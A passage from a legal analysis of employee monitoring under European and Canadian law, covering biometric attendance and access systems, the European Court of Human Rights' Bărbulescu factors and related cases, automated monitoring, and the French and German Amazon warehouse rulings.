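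The German test is demanding because it covers alternatives the employer has not yet tried. A company that moves straight from paper sheets to fingerprints has evidence about paper, but not about whether cards would have been enough. The test also depends partly on the individual worker, so evidence that some colleagues cheated does not easily justify taking the fingerprint of someone who never did.

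Employers can fairly object that the authorities want evidence of fraud that attendance records don't show, since the log looks normal when one worker swipes another's card. But an employer can compare the log with who is actually at work on a few random mornings to estimate the rate of false entries, then see whether warnings or a supervisor at the clock reduce it. None of the three authorities gave a figure for how much fraud would be enough. DLA Piper reads the Serco decision to mean that an employer would need evidence of widespread abuse and of the failure of less intrusive methods, and would be an exception even then.

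### Secure doors

A biometric reader is more likely to pass the necessity test when it controls access than when it records attendance, and France shows this difference most clearly. In 2006 the CNIL approved hand-shape readers for access, working hours and staff canteens. The CNIL's *Délibération no 2012-322 du 20 septembre 2012* (2012) withdrew the approval for working hours. Unions, employers' organisations and labour officials had agreed in consultation that using biometrics to track working hours was disproportionate, mainly because it could damage trust between employer and staff. They also considered badge clocks sufficient.

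The CNIL went beyond that comparison and reasoned that using part of someone's body to manage working hours was disproportionate in itself. It applied this reasoning even to hand-shape readers, although people do not leave their hand shape behind on surfaces as they do fingerprints. The reasoning also matters for a badge that holds the only copy of a worker's biometric template. Such a badge would stop card lending without creating a database, and is probably the best system an employer could offer. But the 2019 rules cover access to premises, devices and applications, not working hours, so the badge does not help with attendance in France.

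The CNIL continued to allow hand readers for access and for the canteen, citing security and a more limited risk to privacy. Security is a good reason to put a reader on a laboratory door, but a much weaker reason to put one in a canteen, where a lent card costs the employer about as little as a lent time card.

Under the 2019 rules, an employer must document the particular context that requires such strong protection and explain why badges or passwords are not enough. It must also carry out an impact assessment and keep a fallback for people who cannot use the reader. Netter points out that much depends on how strict the CNIL is. Biometrics would very rarely be necessary if all workers patiently typed strong passwords and never lost a badge. Netter thinks the CNIL knows that no such workplace exists, so in practice the employer mainly needs to document its choice seriously. Netter also regrets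 that the CNIL does not examine type 2 and 3 systems before they start, since an employer that underestimates the risk need not consult anyone.

In March 2025 Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, received a request for advice on a biometric entry system at a site of the Guardia Civil, a national police force. Visitors, workers and residents would enrol at a terminal and keep their own templates, with no central database. In its *Consulta Previa (Art. 36 RGPD)*, the AEPD concluded that the system was proportionate. It reasoned that cards, passwords and manual registers would very possibly be less effective, because people can lose, lend or tamper with them. It saw no ground for requiring a less intrusive measure that was not equally effective.

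That is almost exactly Serco's argument about cards. Serco could even point to actual abuse, whereas the AEPD acknowledged that the police file could have explained better how the new system improved on earlier ones. The authorities treated the two arguments differently mainly because a card failure at a leisure centre gives someone half an hour's unearned pay, while one at a police compound may let in an intruder. How many failures an authority tolerates before it calls an alternative less effective depends on how serious each failure is, so the necessity step involves a good deal of balancing.

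The AEPD was also less strict about the legal basis. It assessed the site mainly under Spain's law on police data, which requires a statute to authorise the use of biometric data. It accepted a 1986 statute that gives the police the task of guarding public buildings, even though in 2023 it had found Spain's working-time rules not specific enough for biometric clocks. It reasoned that a system that authenticates people locally, with templates they hold themselves, needs less detailed legislation than mass identification, but it still thought that Parliament should legislate.

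ECIJA's *New AEPD legal report on the use of biometrics for access control* (2025) calls the AEPD's opinion a turning point. That seems right for sensitive sites, but less so for ordinary employers. A factory could copy the storage design, but it would not have the police's statutory duty or the classified information that may be on police premises. The opinion also offers no support for using biometrics to record working hours.

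Governments can avoid disputes over legal basis by legislating for particular sites. France did so for its defence ministry with a decree of 14 March 2024, listed in the CNIL's *Contrôle d'accès biométrique de locaux et emprises relevant du ministère des armées*. Türkiye's authority also distinguishes high-security facilities from ordinary attendance tracking. CottGroup reports that even in these facilities, biometric access must be limited to the critical areas and people concerned, and is allowed only where alternatives are insufficient. An employer that uses the entry data for timekeeping may bring the system back under the April decision. Otherwise, a company could use the need to secure one server room to justify fingerprint timekeeping for all its staff.

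Employers cannot always justify fingerprint scans on security grounds, either. According to van Dam, in *Dutch Data Protection Authority Issues Hefty Penalty for Employee Fingerprint Scans*, the Amsterdam District Court reprimanded a shoe chain in 2019 for making staff scan their fingers to open the tills. The department store HEMA, which had planned fingerprint scans for tills and time clocks in all its shops, dropped them at the end of that year.

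### Canada's four questions

Canadian private-sector law has no equivalent of Article 9's list of exceptions, so more depends on proportionality itself. In *Eastmond v Canadian Pacific Railway* (2004), a case about cameras in a rail yard, the Federal Court asked four questions. Is the measure demonstrably necessary to meet a specific need? Is it likely to meet that need effectively? Is the loss of privacy proportional to the benefit? Is there a less invasive way to achieve the same end? These largely correspond to the European steps, although "necessary" here refers to the problem the measure addresses, and the last question considers alternatives separately.

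The test can be generous to employers. The telephone company Telus introduced a system that let employees use its internal network by speaking over the phone. It recognised them by a voice print, a template made from speech. Several workers refused to enrol. In *Turner v Telus Communications* (2007), the Federal Court of Appeal accepted that a reasonable person would consider the company's purpose appropriate. The courts compared voice prints with other methods that offered the same security with comparable cost and operational benefits.

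The Canadian test is easier for an employer to meet than the European one. Under it, an employer could reject passwords because they take longer or cost more to administer, even if they might be just as secure. A British leisure centre making this argument would be describing what the ICO called a further benefit. The Canadian court did, however, require Telus to get workers' consent before taking a voice print.

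Quebec, which has its own privacy statute and regulator, is now much closer to Europe's approach. Its law allows a company to collect only necessary information, even if a worker consents to more. In 2024 the regulator, the Commission d'accès à l'information, ordered the printing company Transcontinental to stop using face recognition to control entry to its premises because the company had not shown that it needed the system. The commission was stricter than the AEPD was a year later, but its case involved a printing business rather than a police site. The decision is also hard to compare directly with *Turner*, since the two cases concern different statutes and a face can identify someone in many more places than a voice print made for a phone line.

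### Why employers lose on attendance

Regulators can reject biometric clocks with unusual confidence because the alternative is familiar. They can point to a card reader, which is cheap and which the employer was often using until recently. To show that productivity scoring is unnecessary, by contrast, they have to work out how else a company might run its warehouse. An employer using biometric clocks also cannot easily claim a broader aim such as "efficiency", because the clocks measure only hours worked, and a fingerprint makes that figure only slightly more accurate.

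Article 9 GDPR then blocks biometric processing even when the employer has a strong business reason for it, although this restriction could loosen if the EU adopts the Commission's proposed exception for biometric verification.

These decisions give workers real but limited protection. If the employer collects no biometric data, there are no templates to steal. But the card that replaces the fingerprint reader logs the same arrival times, and a manager can still discipline someone for being four minutes late.

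## How courts balance employer interests against workers' privacy

An employer that passes the first three steps of the proportionality test can still fail the balancing step, and the GDPR does not say how much weight each side's interests deserve. The best-known list of factors for workplaces comes from the European Court of Human Rights in *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017).

A worker can sue only her state in Strasbourg, not her employer. She has to argue that the national courts failed to protect her private life when they accepted what the employer did, and the Strasbourg court then asks whether they struck a fair balance. It allows them a "margin of appreciation", meaning it accepts any answer within a reasonable range and does not redo the weighing.

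### Reading an employee's messages

Bogdan Bărbulescu, a sales engineer in Bucharest, opened a Yahoo Messenger account at his employer's request to answer customers' questions. The company's rules banned personal use of its computers but did not mention monitoring. In early July 2007 it circulated a notice about a colleague it had dismissed, partly for private internet use, and warned staff that it would monitor and punish misconduct. The company began recording Bărbulescu's messages on 5 July. He signed the notice between 3 and 13 July, possibly after the recording began.

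On 13 July 2007, Bogdan Bărbulescu's employer showed him charts of his internet use and asked for an explanation. He replied in writing that he had used Messenger only for work. Fifty minutes after the first summons, the company confronted him with 45 pages of his messages to his brother and his fiancée, some of them intimate. It dismissed him on 1 August. Two Romanian courts upheld the dismissal, reasoning that the company could not have checked his claim without reading the messages.

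In January 2016, a Chamber of seven Strasbourg judges found by six votes to one that Romania had not violated Article 8 of the Convention. The case then went to the Grand Chamber, a panel of 17 judges that rehears some cases, which found a violation by eleven votes to six in September 2017. It told national courts to consider six factors:

- notice, meaning whether the employer told the worker clearly and in advance that it might monitor her, and how
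- the extent of the monitoring, including how long it lasted, how many people saw the results, and whether the employer read the content of messages or only recorded their flow (who wrote to whom, and when)
- the employer's reasons, which must be weightier if it reads content
- whether a less intrusive method would have achieved the aim
- the consequences for the worker, and whether the employer used the results only for its declared aim
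- safeguards, such as a rule that the employer cannot open messages unless it has warned the worker that it might

The question about less intrusive methods is the same as the GDPR's necessity step. An employer that fails that step loses under the GDPR, but the European Court of Human Rights treats the question as one of six factors, so an employer can do badly on it and still win overall.

The Grand Chamber found that the Romanian courts had skipped most of these questions. They had not established whether Bărbulescu knew the company might read his messages, and a warning counts as prior notice only if it comes before the monitoring starts. They had not properly considered whether the company could have managed without reading everything. One court had cited damage to computer systems, liability for illegal acts online and leaks of trade secrets, but nobody had suggested that Bărbulescu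 exposed the company to any of these risks, so the Grand Chamber called them theoretical. Neither court had considered how serious it was for him to lose his job.

The Grand Chamber awarded Bărbulescu only €1,365, for costs, ten years after his dismissal. It saw no causal link between the violation and his lost wages, and it considered the finding of a violation sufficient compensation for any non-financial harm.

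### Hidden cameras at a supermarket

In *López Ribalda and Others v. Spain* (2019), the Strasbourg court adapted the same factors to video. In 2009, the manager of a supermarket near Barcelona noticed that stock did not match sales, with losses of more than €82,000 between February and June. On 15 June he installed visible cameras at the entrances and exits and hidden cameras pointing at the tills, and told staff only about the visible ones. The hidden cameras filmed cashiers cancelling purchases and letting customers and colleagues leave with goods they had not paid for. The company dismissed fourteen people, five of whom took their case to the court.

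Spanish law required the company to inform people before collecting their data. The Spanish courts treated the missing notice as irrelevant to proportionality and upheld the dismissals. In January 2018 a Strasbourg Chamber found a violation, with one judge dissenting. The Chamber objected that the cameras had filmed everyone at the tills throughout their working hours, with no time limit. It thought the company could have protected itself while giving staff at least a general warning.

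The Grand Chamber reversed this in October 2019 by 14 votes to three (Strasbourg Observers, 2019). It reasoned that workers can expect a great deal of privacy in toilets and cloakrooms, a lot in a closed office, and much less at a till where customers can see them. The filming stopped after ten days. Only the manager, the company's lawyer and the union representative watched the recordings before the workers learned of them, and the company used them only to find and discipline those responsible. Since several employees seemed to be involved, warning any of them might have defeated the purpose of the filming.

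The Grand Chamber held that only an overriding requirement to protect significant interests can excuse a lack of notice, and that a slight suspicion does not justify covert filming. In this case, the employer reasonably suspected serious misconduct and had identified large losses.

The court's reasoning was weakest on alternatives to secret filming. It admitted that the Spanish courts should ideally have examined them more closely, but did not hold this against Spain. The three dissenters thought that a warning about cameras would have been enough to stop further thefts, and that the company should have gone to the police to find out who had committed the earlier ones. They also wanted a third party to verify an employer's suspicion before it films anyone in secret, so that it cannot invent the justification afterwards. That seems a sensible safeguard, especially as it would do little more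 than delay an honest employer.

The dissenters also distinguished *Köpke* (2010), an earlier German case that the Grand Chamber had treated as similar. An employer had covertly filmed a supermarket cashier for two weeks, and the Strasbourg court rejected her complaint as manifestly ill-founded. But only two employees were under suspicion in that case, while the Spanish cameras covered everyone who worked at the tills.

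### Tracking a company car

*Florindo de Almeida Vasconcelos Gramaxo v. Portugal* (2022) concerned a medical representative for a pharmaceutical company. In 2011 the company fitted GPS devices to its representatives' cars, mainly to check the distances they drove, and Gramaxo signed a document explaining this. He could use the car privately if he paid for the mileage, but the device ran around the clock and he was not allowed to switch it off. The company compared the GPS data with his own reports and concluded that he had exaggerated his work mileage to hide private trips and had worked less than eight hours a day. It dismissed him in 2014.

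The Portuguese appeal court disregarded the data on the worker's hours and relied only on the distances travelled. The Strasbourg court found no violation by four votes to three, holding that the appeal court had limited the intrusion to what was strictly necessary for monitoring the company's expenses.

This reasoning is hard to accept. A judge who disregards location data years later does not undo their collection, and by then the device had recorded Gramaxo's evening and weekend movements for about three years. A device that logged only the distance driven each day would have served the only aim the appeal court accepted.

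In Cooperante's *Just more surveillance* (2023), the labour lawyer Michele Molè reports that the three dissenters called the interference serious and noted that the Portuguese data protection authority had pointed the company to less intrusive means. Molè describes the monitoring as covert, whereas the Strasbourg court stresses in its summary that Gramaxo knew about the GPS. Both descriptions have some basis, because the company added a second, hidden device after finding that someone was switching off the first one every day. According to Maynooth University, Molè and David Mangan argue in a later article that the judgment shows courts treating some technologies as necessary to protect the employer's interests, which seems to put those technologies beyond scrutiny.

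### Phone records without the conversations

The newest of these rulings, *Guyvan v. Ukraine* (2025), became final in February 2026. Petro Guyvan used one mobile phone for work and private calls. His employer paid for it up to a monthly limit, but he had to cover roaming charges unless he was on a business trip. In 2015 the company noticed that his phone had been roaming abroad on days when the attendance register showed him at work. It asked the phone operator for 13 months of records and received the time and length of each communication, the country, and the other party's number, but not the content. The company later dismissed him for absence.

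Guyvan complained that his employer had collected his personal data unlawfully. Three levels of Ukrainian courts rejected his complaint because they did not consider his phone records personal data. All seven Strasbourg judges found a violation. They accepted that the company could obtain phone records to work out who should pay for which calls, but found that it had used them for an unrelated purpose, to find out where he was. It had also obtained the phone numbers of the people he was in contact with, which it did not need for checking his attendance.

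The judges left the question of whether the monitoring was justified to the Ukrainian courts, which had never applied the *Bărbulescu* factors. The employer had a fairly strong case, since it had specific grounds for suspicion and never listened to a call. A Ukrainian court that had applied the factors could quite possibly have ruled for the company without violating the Convention.

### What "no violation" means

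The Strasbourg court found a violation over nine days of messages but not over three years of location tracking. These outcomes make more sense as a judgment on the national courts than as a ranking of how intrusive the monitoring was, which they fit poorly. The courts in Romania and Ukraine had failed to ask the relevant questions, as had those in *Antović and Mirković v. Montenegro* (2017), a case about cameras in university lecture halls, where the domestic courts had denied that private life was at stake. The courts in Spain and Portugal had weighed both sides and explained the result.

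A finding of "no violation" therefore does not mean that the employer obeyed the law. The Grand Chamber pointed out in *López Ribalda* that the supermarket workers could have complained to the Spanish data protection authority, which had the power to fine the company for failing to inform them. In Portugal, the data protection authority closed Gramaxo's complaint in 2013 but later banned his employer from using GPS in its company cars. act legal's *GPS in Company Vehicles* reports that the Lisbon Court of Appeal recently reaffirmed a restrictive reading of the Portuguese Labour Code's rules on remote surveillance.

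*Gramaxo* does not give employers permission to track their drivers, and national law can be much stricter, as it is in Germany.

### Germany requires suspicion first

In 2015 a German IT company emailed its staff that it would log and save all internet traffic, and asked anyone who disagreed to say so within a week. Nobody did. The company then installed a keylogger on a web developer's computer to record every keystroke and take regular screenshots. According to Buse's *The Federal Labour Court on data collected by keyloggers*, the employer concluded from the data that he had programmed a computer game during working hours and handled emails for his father's company. It dismissed him without notice.

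Germany's Federal Labour Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht) ruled on 27 July 2017 that the employer could not use the keylogger data in the dismissal proceedings, and the dismissal failed. The court's annual report, *Jahresbericht 2017*, calls keylogging a massive interference with a person's right to control information about herself. An employer may not do it "ins Blaue hinein" (roughly, "on the off chance"), but needs a suspicion, based on concrete facts, that the monitored worker has committed a crime or another serious breach of duty. The developer's silence after the email did not count as consent. In *Bundesarbeitsgericht Mit Daten aus illegaler Spähsoftware lässt sich kein Kündigungsgrund beweisen* (2017), the data protection commissioner of the state of Baden-Württemberg (LfDI) welcomed the judgment as a milestone.

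The suspicion required for covert surveillance is modest. In *2 AZR 395/15* (2016), the Bundesarbeitsgericht held that an initial suspicion is enough if it goes beyond vague hints and mere conjecture. In June 2017 it applied comparable conditions to an employer's use of a private detective to watch an employee suspected of a serious breach of duty that was not a crime.

According to the annual report, less intrusive checks on employees who are not under suspicion can still be lawful under the court's ruling, especially if the employer carries them out openly, chooses what to check by abstract criteria, puts no particular employee under suspicion, and aims to prevent misconduct. For example, an employer could probably announce that it will check the web addresses visited from a few randomly chosen computers each month, but it could not record everything a developer types to see what turns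 up.

Under this approach, notice matters less than whether the employer had a well-founded suspicion. The German employer lost even though it had announced its logging, while the Spanish supermarket's dismissals stood even though it had hidden its cameras. Suspicion explains both results better than notice does.

### Can judges reach whatever result they like?

The main objection to the *Bărbulescu* factors is that they have no set weights. A judge who wants to accept the supermarket's cameras can stress that they ran for ten days and that three people watched the footage, while one who wants to reject them can stress that they filmed cashiers all day without warning. Both would be applying the factors correctly, so workers and employers cannot tell from the list how a judge will rule.

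The votes support this objection. The six dissenters in *Bărbulescu* broadly accepted the majority's general principles, including the six factors, but still thought Romania had done enough. They noted that the monitoring was brief, that only people involved in the disciplinary proceedings saw the messages, and that Bărbulescu had falsely denied using Messenger privately. They also thought the company's rules and notice had given him enough warning. Across the two rounds, 24 different judges ruled on his case and split 12 to 12.

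That count overstates the problem a little, because the 2016 judges did not yet have the list of factors. The reversal in *López Ribalda* is a better test, since the Chamber ruled four months after the Grand Chamber had published the list. The Chamber and the Grand Chamber described the same facts differently. The Chamber regarded the filming as unlimited in time because the manager had set no end date. The Grand Chamber acknowledged this but replied that the filming had lasted only ten days. Judges have no rule on whether to consider what an employer planned or what it did.

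Defenders of the factors can reply that even an unweighted list makes judges answer particular questions, and that the answers influence their decisions. Six judges sat in both Grand Chamber cases. They split three to three over Bărbulescu, but all six voted against the supermarket workers. The three who changed sides had gone from a case about intimate messages and theoretical risks to one about a public till and large, documented losses, and one would hope that judges respond to such differences. Judge De Gaetano, however, was in the majority against Bărbulescu in 2016 and then dissented in favour of the supermarket workers.

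The reply is strongest where national courts have ignored the questions, as in *Guyvan*, where all seven judges agreed. But such rulings protect workers less than they seem to, because a national court can work through the list of questions and still side with the employer. Chatzinikolaou (2017) made a similar point soon after the *Bărbulescu* judgment, which had relieved many people, and wrote that whether they could be complacent depended on the grounds for the violation. Those grounds were mostly about what the Romanian courts had failed to examine.

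The objection seems right only about close cases. The factors make it very hard to defend an employer that secretly reads private messages for no particular reason, but they do not settle cases where an employer has a decent reason and goes somewhat too far.

The German rule is more predictable because it makes one factor, the employer's reasons, a condition for using the most intrusive methods. An employer without a factual suspicion cannot justify those methods by keeping the monitoring brief or limiting who sees the results. Judges still have to decide when a hint becomes a suspicion, but that question is narrower than whether the monitoring was fair overall.

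### When only software reads the data

In the cases so far, a person eventually read the messages, watched the footage or checked the mileage. An employer can now have software analyse every message and show a manager only what it flags. Molè observed in 2023 that the Strasbourg court had not yet had the chance to rule on AI surveillance at work, and *Guyvan* concerned ordinary phone records. How the factors apply to AI monitoring is therefore partly a matter of inference.

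An employer would probably fail if it argued that monitoring does not affect workers' privacy when no human reads the data. In *Copland v. the United Kingdom* (2007), a college had monitored an employee's use of the phone, email and internet without her knowledge. The European Court of Human Rights' factsheet *Surveillance at workplace* (2022) explains that collecting and storing the information was already an interference, even though the college had not used it against her. An employer would have a better argument if its software analysed data live and stored nothing, because the Strasbourg court does not treat a camera that watches a public place without recording as an interference in itself. But software that attaches a score or a flag to a worker's name creates a record about her.

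Extent is the hardest factor to apply. Suppose employees at each of two companies send 100,000 emails a week. At the first, a manager reads 50 emails chosen at random. At the second, software analyses all 100,000 and shows the manager the 50 it finds most suspicious. The two companies look equally intrusive if judges count the people with access to the results, but the second is far more intrusive if they consider how much of the correspondence the employer examined, and for how long. The Strasbourg court has told judges to consider both measures, but not which matters more. The dissenters in *López Ribalda* distrusted the number of viewers as a measure, since anyone with access to stored recordings can view them from anywhere and leave little trace.

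An employer could also argue that its AI monitoring software is less intrusive than a manager who reads everything. That would be a good argument if a manager would otherwise have read everything, but hardly any company could afford that. Judges should therefore compare the software with what the employer would realistically have done without it, which in most offices is very little monitoring.

The employer's reasons are the biggest obstacle to justifying continuous analysis, which starts before anyone is under suspicion and is often meant to find someone to suspect. The German keylogger ruling requires facts supporting a suspicion before monitoring begins, so an employer that logged everything could hardly justify the logging with a flag from the same software. The exception for open checks based on abstract criteria leaves room for some automated tools. A filter that stops any outgoing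 email containing a customer's card number would plausibly qualify, since it treats everyone alike and prevents a specific kind of harm.

Software that scores each worker is harder to fit into that exception. In *1 ABR 46/15* (2017), the Bundesarbeitsgericht considered an agreement between an employer and its works council, which represents employees, on a system for producing workload statistics. The system permanently recorded, stored and evaluated individual steps of employees' work by quantitative criteria, throughout their working time. The court classed this as a serious interference, although the system measured only work and read no private messages. That reasoning is relevant to any employer that measures work step by step, including Amazon, whose warehouse scanners led to litigation in France.

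Notice is more difficult to give when software draws conclusions about workers. The *Bărbulescu* factors call for a warning that is clear about the nature of the monitoring. A worker would not learn from a notice about using AI to protect company systems that the program also estimates whether she is likely to resign. If the employer later updates the program to infer something new, the old notice no longer describes what the program does.

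Safeguards may matter most in practice because they can limit what happens after the software flags a message. An employer could require a second person's approval before a manager opens it, delete unflagged results the same day, and let the worker see and contest the flag before any disciplinary step. These safeguards would not reduce the amount of data the software analyses.

The Strasbourg court left room for stricter rulings in *Köpke*, saying that the competing interests might carry different weight in future as technology makes more sophisticated intrusions possible. Judges could rely on that remark to treat permanent automated analysis as a serious intrusion even if nobody reads the data, but it does not oblige them to.

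## Measuring productivity: the Amazon warehouse cases

The fullest application of the proportionality test to productivity software comes from Amazon's warehouses in France, where the regulator and the highest administrative court disagreed about the same three measurements. On 27 December 2023 the regulator, the CNIL, fined Amazon France Logistique, which runs the warehouses, €32 million, mostly for monitoring its workers too closely. On 23 December 2025 the court, the Conseil d'État, found all three measurements lawful (ruling no. 492830), but it held that Amazon had stored the results for too long and reduced the fine to €15 million. In Germany, an administrative court had already accepted continuous measurement at another Amazon warehouse, and the regulator there appealed.

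### From a barcode to a performance record

When a warehouse worker clocks in, Amazon assigns her to a direct or an indirect task. Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR* explains that direct tasks are tied to the flow of goods: receiving items, storing them, picking them for orders and packing them. For these she uses a handheld scanner, which identifies her, gives her instructions and reads the labels on the goods. According to the CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024), each scan creates a record, which Amazon uses to calculate indicators of each worker's productivity, inactivity and quality of work.

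When a worker in an Amazon warehouse puts an item on a shelf, she scans it so that Amazon can find it when a customer orders it. The scan also records who she is and the time, so software can work out how many items she stores per hour and how long she pauses. Amazon could not run the warehouse without the scanners, and it needs no other equipment to measure her work. A worker who stores 200 items an hour for seven hours generates 1,400 records in a shift and about 30,000 in a month. Wolters Kluwer reports that in 2019 Amazon had 6,200 warehouse workers in France and another 21,000 on temporary contracts.

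Amazon supervisors used the data to follow work in real time, so that they could help a struggling worker or move people to a task that was falling behind. The company also used the data to plan work, assess each worker weekly and train staff.

The CNIL did not object to these aims, and accepted that the heavy constraints on Amazon's business and its high performance targets could justify the scanners. This was generous, because it let targets Amazon had chosen for itself count as a reason to measure its workers closely. A company that promised slower deliveries would have a weaker case for the same scanners. But it is hard to see what else a regulator could do, since the freedom to conduct a business includes deciding what to promise customers.

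### Three indicators

The CNIL singled out three indicators that, in its view, Amazon could not base on legitimate interests.

The first indicator, which Amazon calls the "Stow Machine Gun", signals an error when a worker storing goods scans an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one. At that pace she would be shelving more than 48 items a minute, so she has probably scanned several in a row without putting each one in its place. The CNIL objected that Amazon could monitor any act of storage to the nearest second and hold an error against a worker for storing items too quickly.

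The Conseil d'État took a milder view, according to PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32m to €15m over warehouse monitoring*. It held that the indicator exists to help Amazon find and correct handling and storage errors. The indicator does not dictate how fast anyone works, and it applies to only one of the four direct tasks.

The court seems right about this indicator. It has a very narrow aim, which is to find goods that someone may have put in the wrong place, and it discourages rushing. But Amazon also measures the same worker's productivity, so she could face criticism both for being slow and for hurrying. How much pressure the indicator creates depends on the targets used alongside it.

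The "idle time" indicator shows when a scanner has been inactive for more than ten continuous minutes during a direct task. The CNIL considered it illegal to measure interruptions so precisely, because workers might have to justify every break. It also thought that assessing or training workers did not justify recording these periods at all. The Conseil d'État regarded ten minutes as a substantial period. It noted that shorter or more frequent pauses do not trigger the indicator, and that the indicator does not govern workers' legal breaks.

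An inactive scanner is only weak evidence of an inactive worker. She may be clearing a blocked conveyor, helping a colleague or waiting for goods to arrive, and often only she can explain why. A supervisor who comes over after ten minutes to ask whether something is wrong may help her, but one who demands an explanation every time does not. Both supervisors would be using the same data, which helps to explain why the CNIL and the court described the indicator so differently.

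The third indicator, "latency under ten minutes", signals interruptions of one to ten minutes, according to the CNIL. The Conseil d'État understood it to cover only the time immediately before and after a scheduled break. It might show that a worker stopped scanning six minutes before lunch. The court found that an indicator limited to these moments did not intrude excessively on workers' privacy or working conditions.

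The CNIL took the latency indicator to cover the whole day. On that reading, Amazon can combine it with the idle-time indicator to flag every pause longer than a minute, including a trip to the toilet. The CNIL believed this let Amazon constantly monitor any interruption on a direct task, "even for a very short time". The court saw the two indicators as separate and took the latency indicator to cover only the minutes around breaks. An eight-minute pause in the middle of the morning would then trigger neither indicator, and a good deal of the shift would go unflagged.

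### Where the CNIL and the court parted

The Conseil d'État reversed the CNIL on necessity and balancing. Suitability was not in dispute. According to ACA-Europe's *Aperçu des mois de décembre 2025 et janvier 2026* (2026), a digest from the association of the EU's supreme administrative courts, the court found that the indicators neither exceeded what Amazon's legitimate interests required nor excessively harmed workers' rights to private life or to healthy and safe working conditions.

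On necessity, the CNIL had argued that Amazon already had many real-time indicators, for individuals and groups, with which it could ensure quality and safety. The same kind of argument defeated fingerprint clocks, but it is harder to sustain in a warehouse. A worker's average speed does not reveal that she scanned one batch of toothbrushes in a burst, so the other indicators are not a real substitute if Amazon wants to detect that.

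The CNIL and the Conseil d'État disagreed more fundamentally about balancing, because the CNIL considered what the system observes and the court considered what it reports. To detect that two scans were 1.25 seconds apart, software has to time every pair of scans, so it observes the worker for her whole shift even if it never flags her. The court gave weight to how rarely each indicator appears and how little it demands of the worker when it does. The same question arises when an employer's software analyses every email but shows a manager only a few of them.

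The court's approach has some merit. Judges can check what an indicator reports, and most workers probably care more about a flag that reaches their supervisor than about timings nobody looks at. But under this approach, an employer could justify almost any continuous monitoring by setting the reporting thresholds high enough, and AI makes it much cheaper to observe everything and report only a little.

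The court's approach also makes it difficult to consider the indicators together. Each one looks modest when judges examine it separately, but workers are subject to all of them at once, along with the general productivity figures. The CNIL emphasised that Amazon's system differed from traditional supervision because it was exhaustive and permanent, and that it put workers under continuous pressure. The CNIL seems to have had the better argument here, although it weakened its case by attacking three indicators individually while accepting other real-time indicators that must cause a good part of the pressure.

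The CNIL and the Conseil d'État also treated the workers' position differently. The CNIL had described warehouse employees as vulnerable people who needed greater protection. PPC Land reports that the Conseil d'État considered this relevant only to the decision to publish the penalty, not to whether Amazon had broken the law. The workers' vulnerability therefore played no part in the balancing, where it could have counted for a lot. More than three quarters of the warehouse workforce in 2019 was temporary, and a worker who hopes for another contract is badly placed to dispute a flag with her supervisor.

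After the CNIL's decision, the French lawyer Botchorichvili wrote in *CNIL sanctions Amazon France Logistique for excessive employee monitoring* that the case demonstrated "the high bar there is for employee monitoring". The Conseil d'État has since lowered that bar considerably for the measurements themselves.

### Why 31 days of storage was too much

The Conseil d'État did agree with the CNIL that Amazon breached data minimisation by keeping every worker's quality and productivity indicators for 31 days. An employer with a valid legal basis for creating data must still respect that principle. The GDPR has a separate rule on storage periods, but applying data minimisation here makes sense because the problem was the amount of detail as well as the length of time.

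The court considered Amazon's stated purposes for the data, which were reassigning employees, advising and supporting them, planning work and evaluating performance. None of these obviously requires a month of detailed records. A supervisor needs to know where the backlog is now to move someone from packing to picking, and how a struggling worker is doing now to help her. The CNIL thought that real-time data, together with a selection of data aggregated by the week, for example, would be enough for both. It also thought that weekly statistics for each worker would show how well she had mastered a task, whether she needed training and which team she would suit.

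In the toothbrush example, a weekly summary would record that the worker stored 7,000 items and made four errors. The detailed log would also record that her scanner was inactive for 14 minutes on Tuesday morning. The summary is enough for Amazon to decide whether she needs training. Three weeks later, the record of those 14 minutes would mainly be useful to a manager looking for something to hold against her.

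Amazon lost because it could not justify storing all the indicators for the same period. The company had the burden of proof, and the court found that it had not established why it needed each indicator for as long as 31 days. ACA-Europe's digest stresses that Amazon had stored the indicators without differentiating between them, and for various purposes.

The court did not set a maximum retention period, whereas Luxembourg limits camera footage to eight days. An employer could presumably keep a particular indicator for a month if it explained why, perhaps because some storage errors only come to light when a customer orders the missing item. A company with good lawyers may be able to write such an explanation for more indicators than it needs, but having to explain each one still constrains an employer that would otherwise keep everything by default.

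Deleting detailed logs can also hurt workers. A worker with a poor weekly average may need a log to prove that the conveyor broke down on Thursday, but that log may already be gone. Short storage protects workers best if they see their weekly figures while there is still time to dispute them.

### From €32 million to €15 million

The CNIL justified the size of the original fine on the grounds that the monitoring affected several thousand people and kept them under continuous pressure. It also considered that these constraints contributed directly to Amazon's profits and gave it an advantage over other online sellers.

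Because the Conseil d'État found the three indicators lawful, it could not punish Amazon for them. It could still punish the company for the excessive data storage and for some breaches that Amazon did not contest. Until April 2020, Amazon had not made sure that temporary workers received its privacy policy before it collected their data. It had also not properly informed employees and visitors about its video surveillance, and it had protected the video software with a weak password and an account that several people shared.

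PPC Land reports that the reduced fine rests mainly on Amazon's storage of the data. Given the volume of data, the court called the breach serious negligence, and it held that Amazon could not have been unaware that the practice was unlawful. This is a severe judgment on what could look like a technical fault. The court left almost half of the fine in place even though it had rejected the CNIL's most prominent objections.

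Outsiders cannot calculate how much each indicator contributed to the €32 million fine. Amazon complained that the CNIL had not explained the figure, and the court replied that French law does not require an explanation. Divided among the 27,200 people who worked in the warehouses in 2019, €15 million comes to about €550 each, but the money goes to the state. The court ruled six years after the CNIL's inspections, so many of the temporary workers had probably left long before.

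### A German court accepts continuous measurement

Amazon's warehouse at Winsen, in the German state of Lower Saxony, uses similar scanners. In 2020 the state's data protection commissioner prohibited the company from continuously collecting minute-by-minute data on the quantity and quality of each employee's work. Amazon sued, and on 9 February 2023 the Hanover administrative court overturned the ban.

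The legal newsletter of DFN (2023), Germany's national research network, describes the court's reasoning. The judges held part of the hearing in the warehouse. They found that workers' output fluctuated considerably between parts of the process, and that Amazon responded by moving people around. Without real-time data on quantity and quality, it could not react to disruptions quickly enough to prevent a backlog of goods and meet its delivery guarantees. The data also helped Amazon see who needed training and gave it an objective basis for feedback and promotions.

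The court weighed these benefits against the workers' right to control information about themselves. It considered the intrusion limited because Amazon collected the data openly and the scanners did not record conversations or physical movements. In its view, the monitoring affected only the workers' professional lives, not their private sphere. The court saw no unreasonable pressure to perform, because Amazon also considered other abilities and personal qualities when it made decisions about staff.

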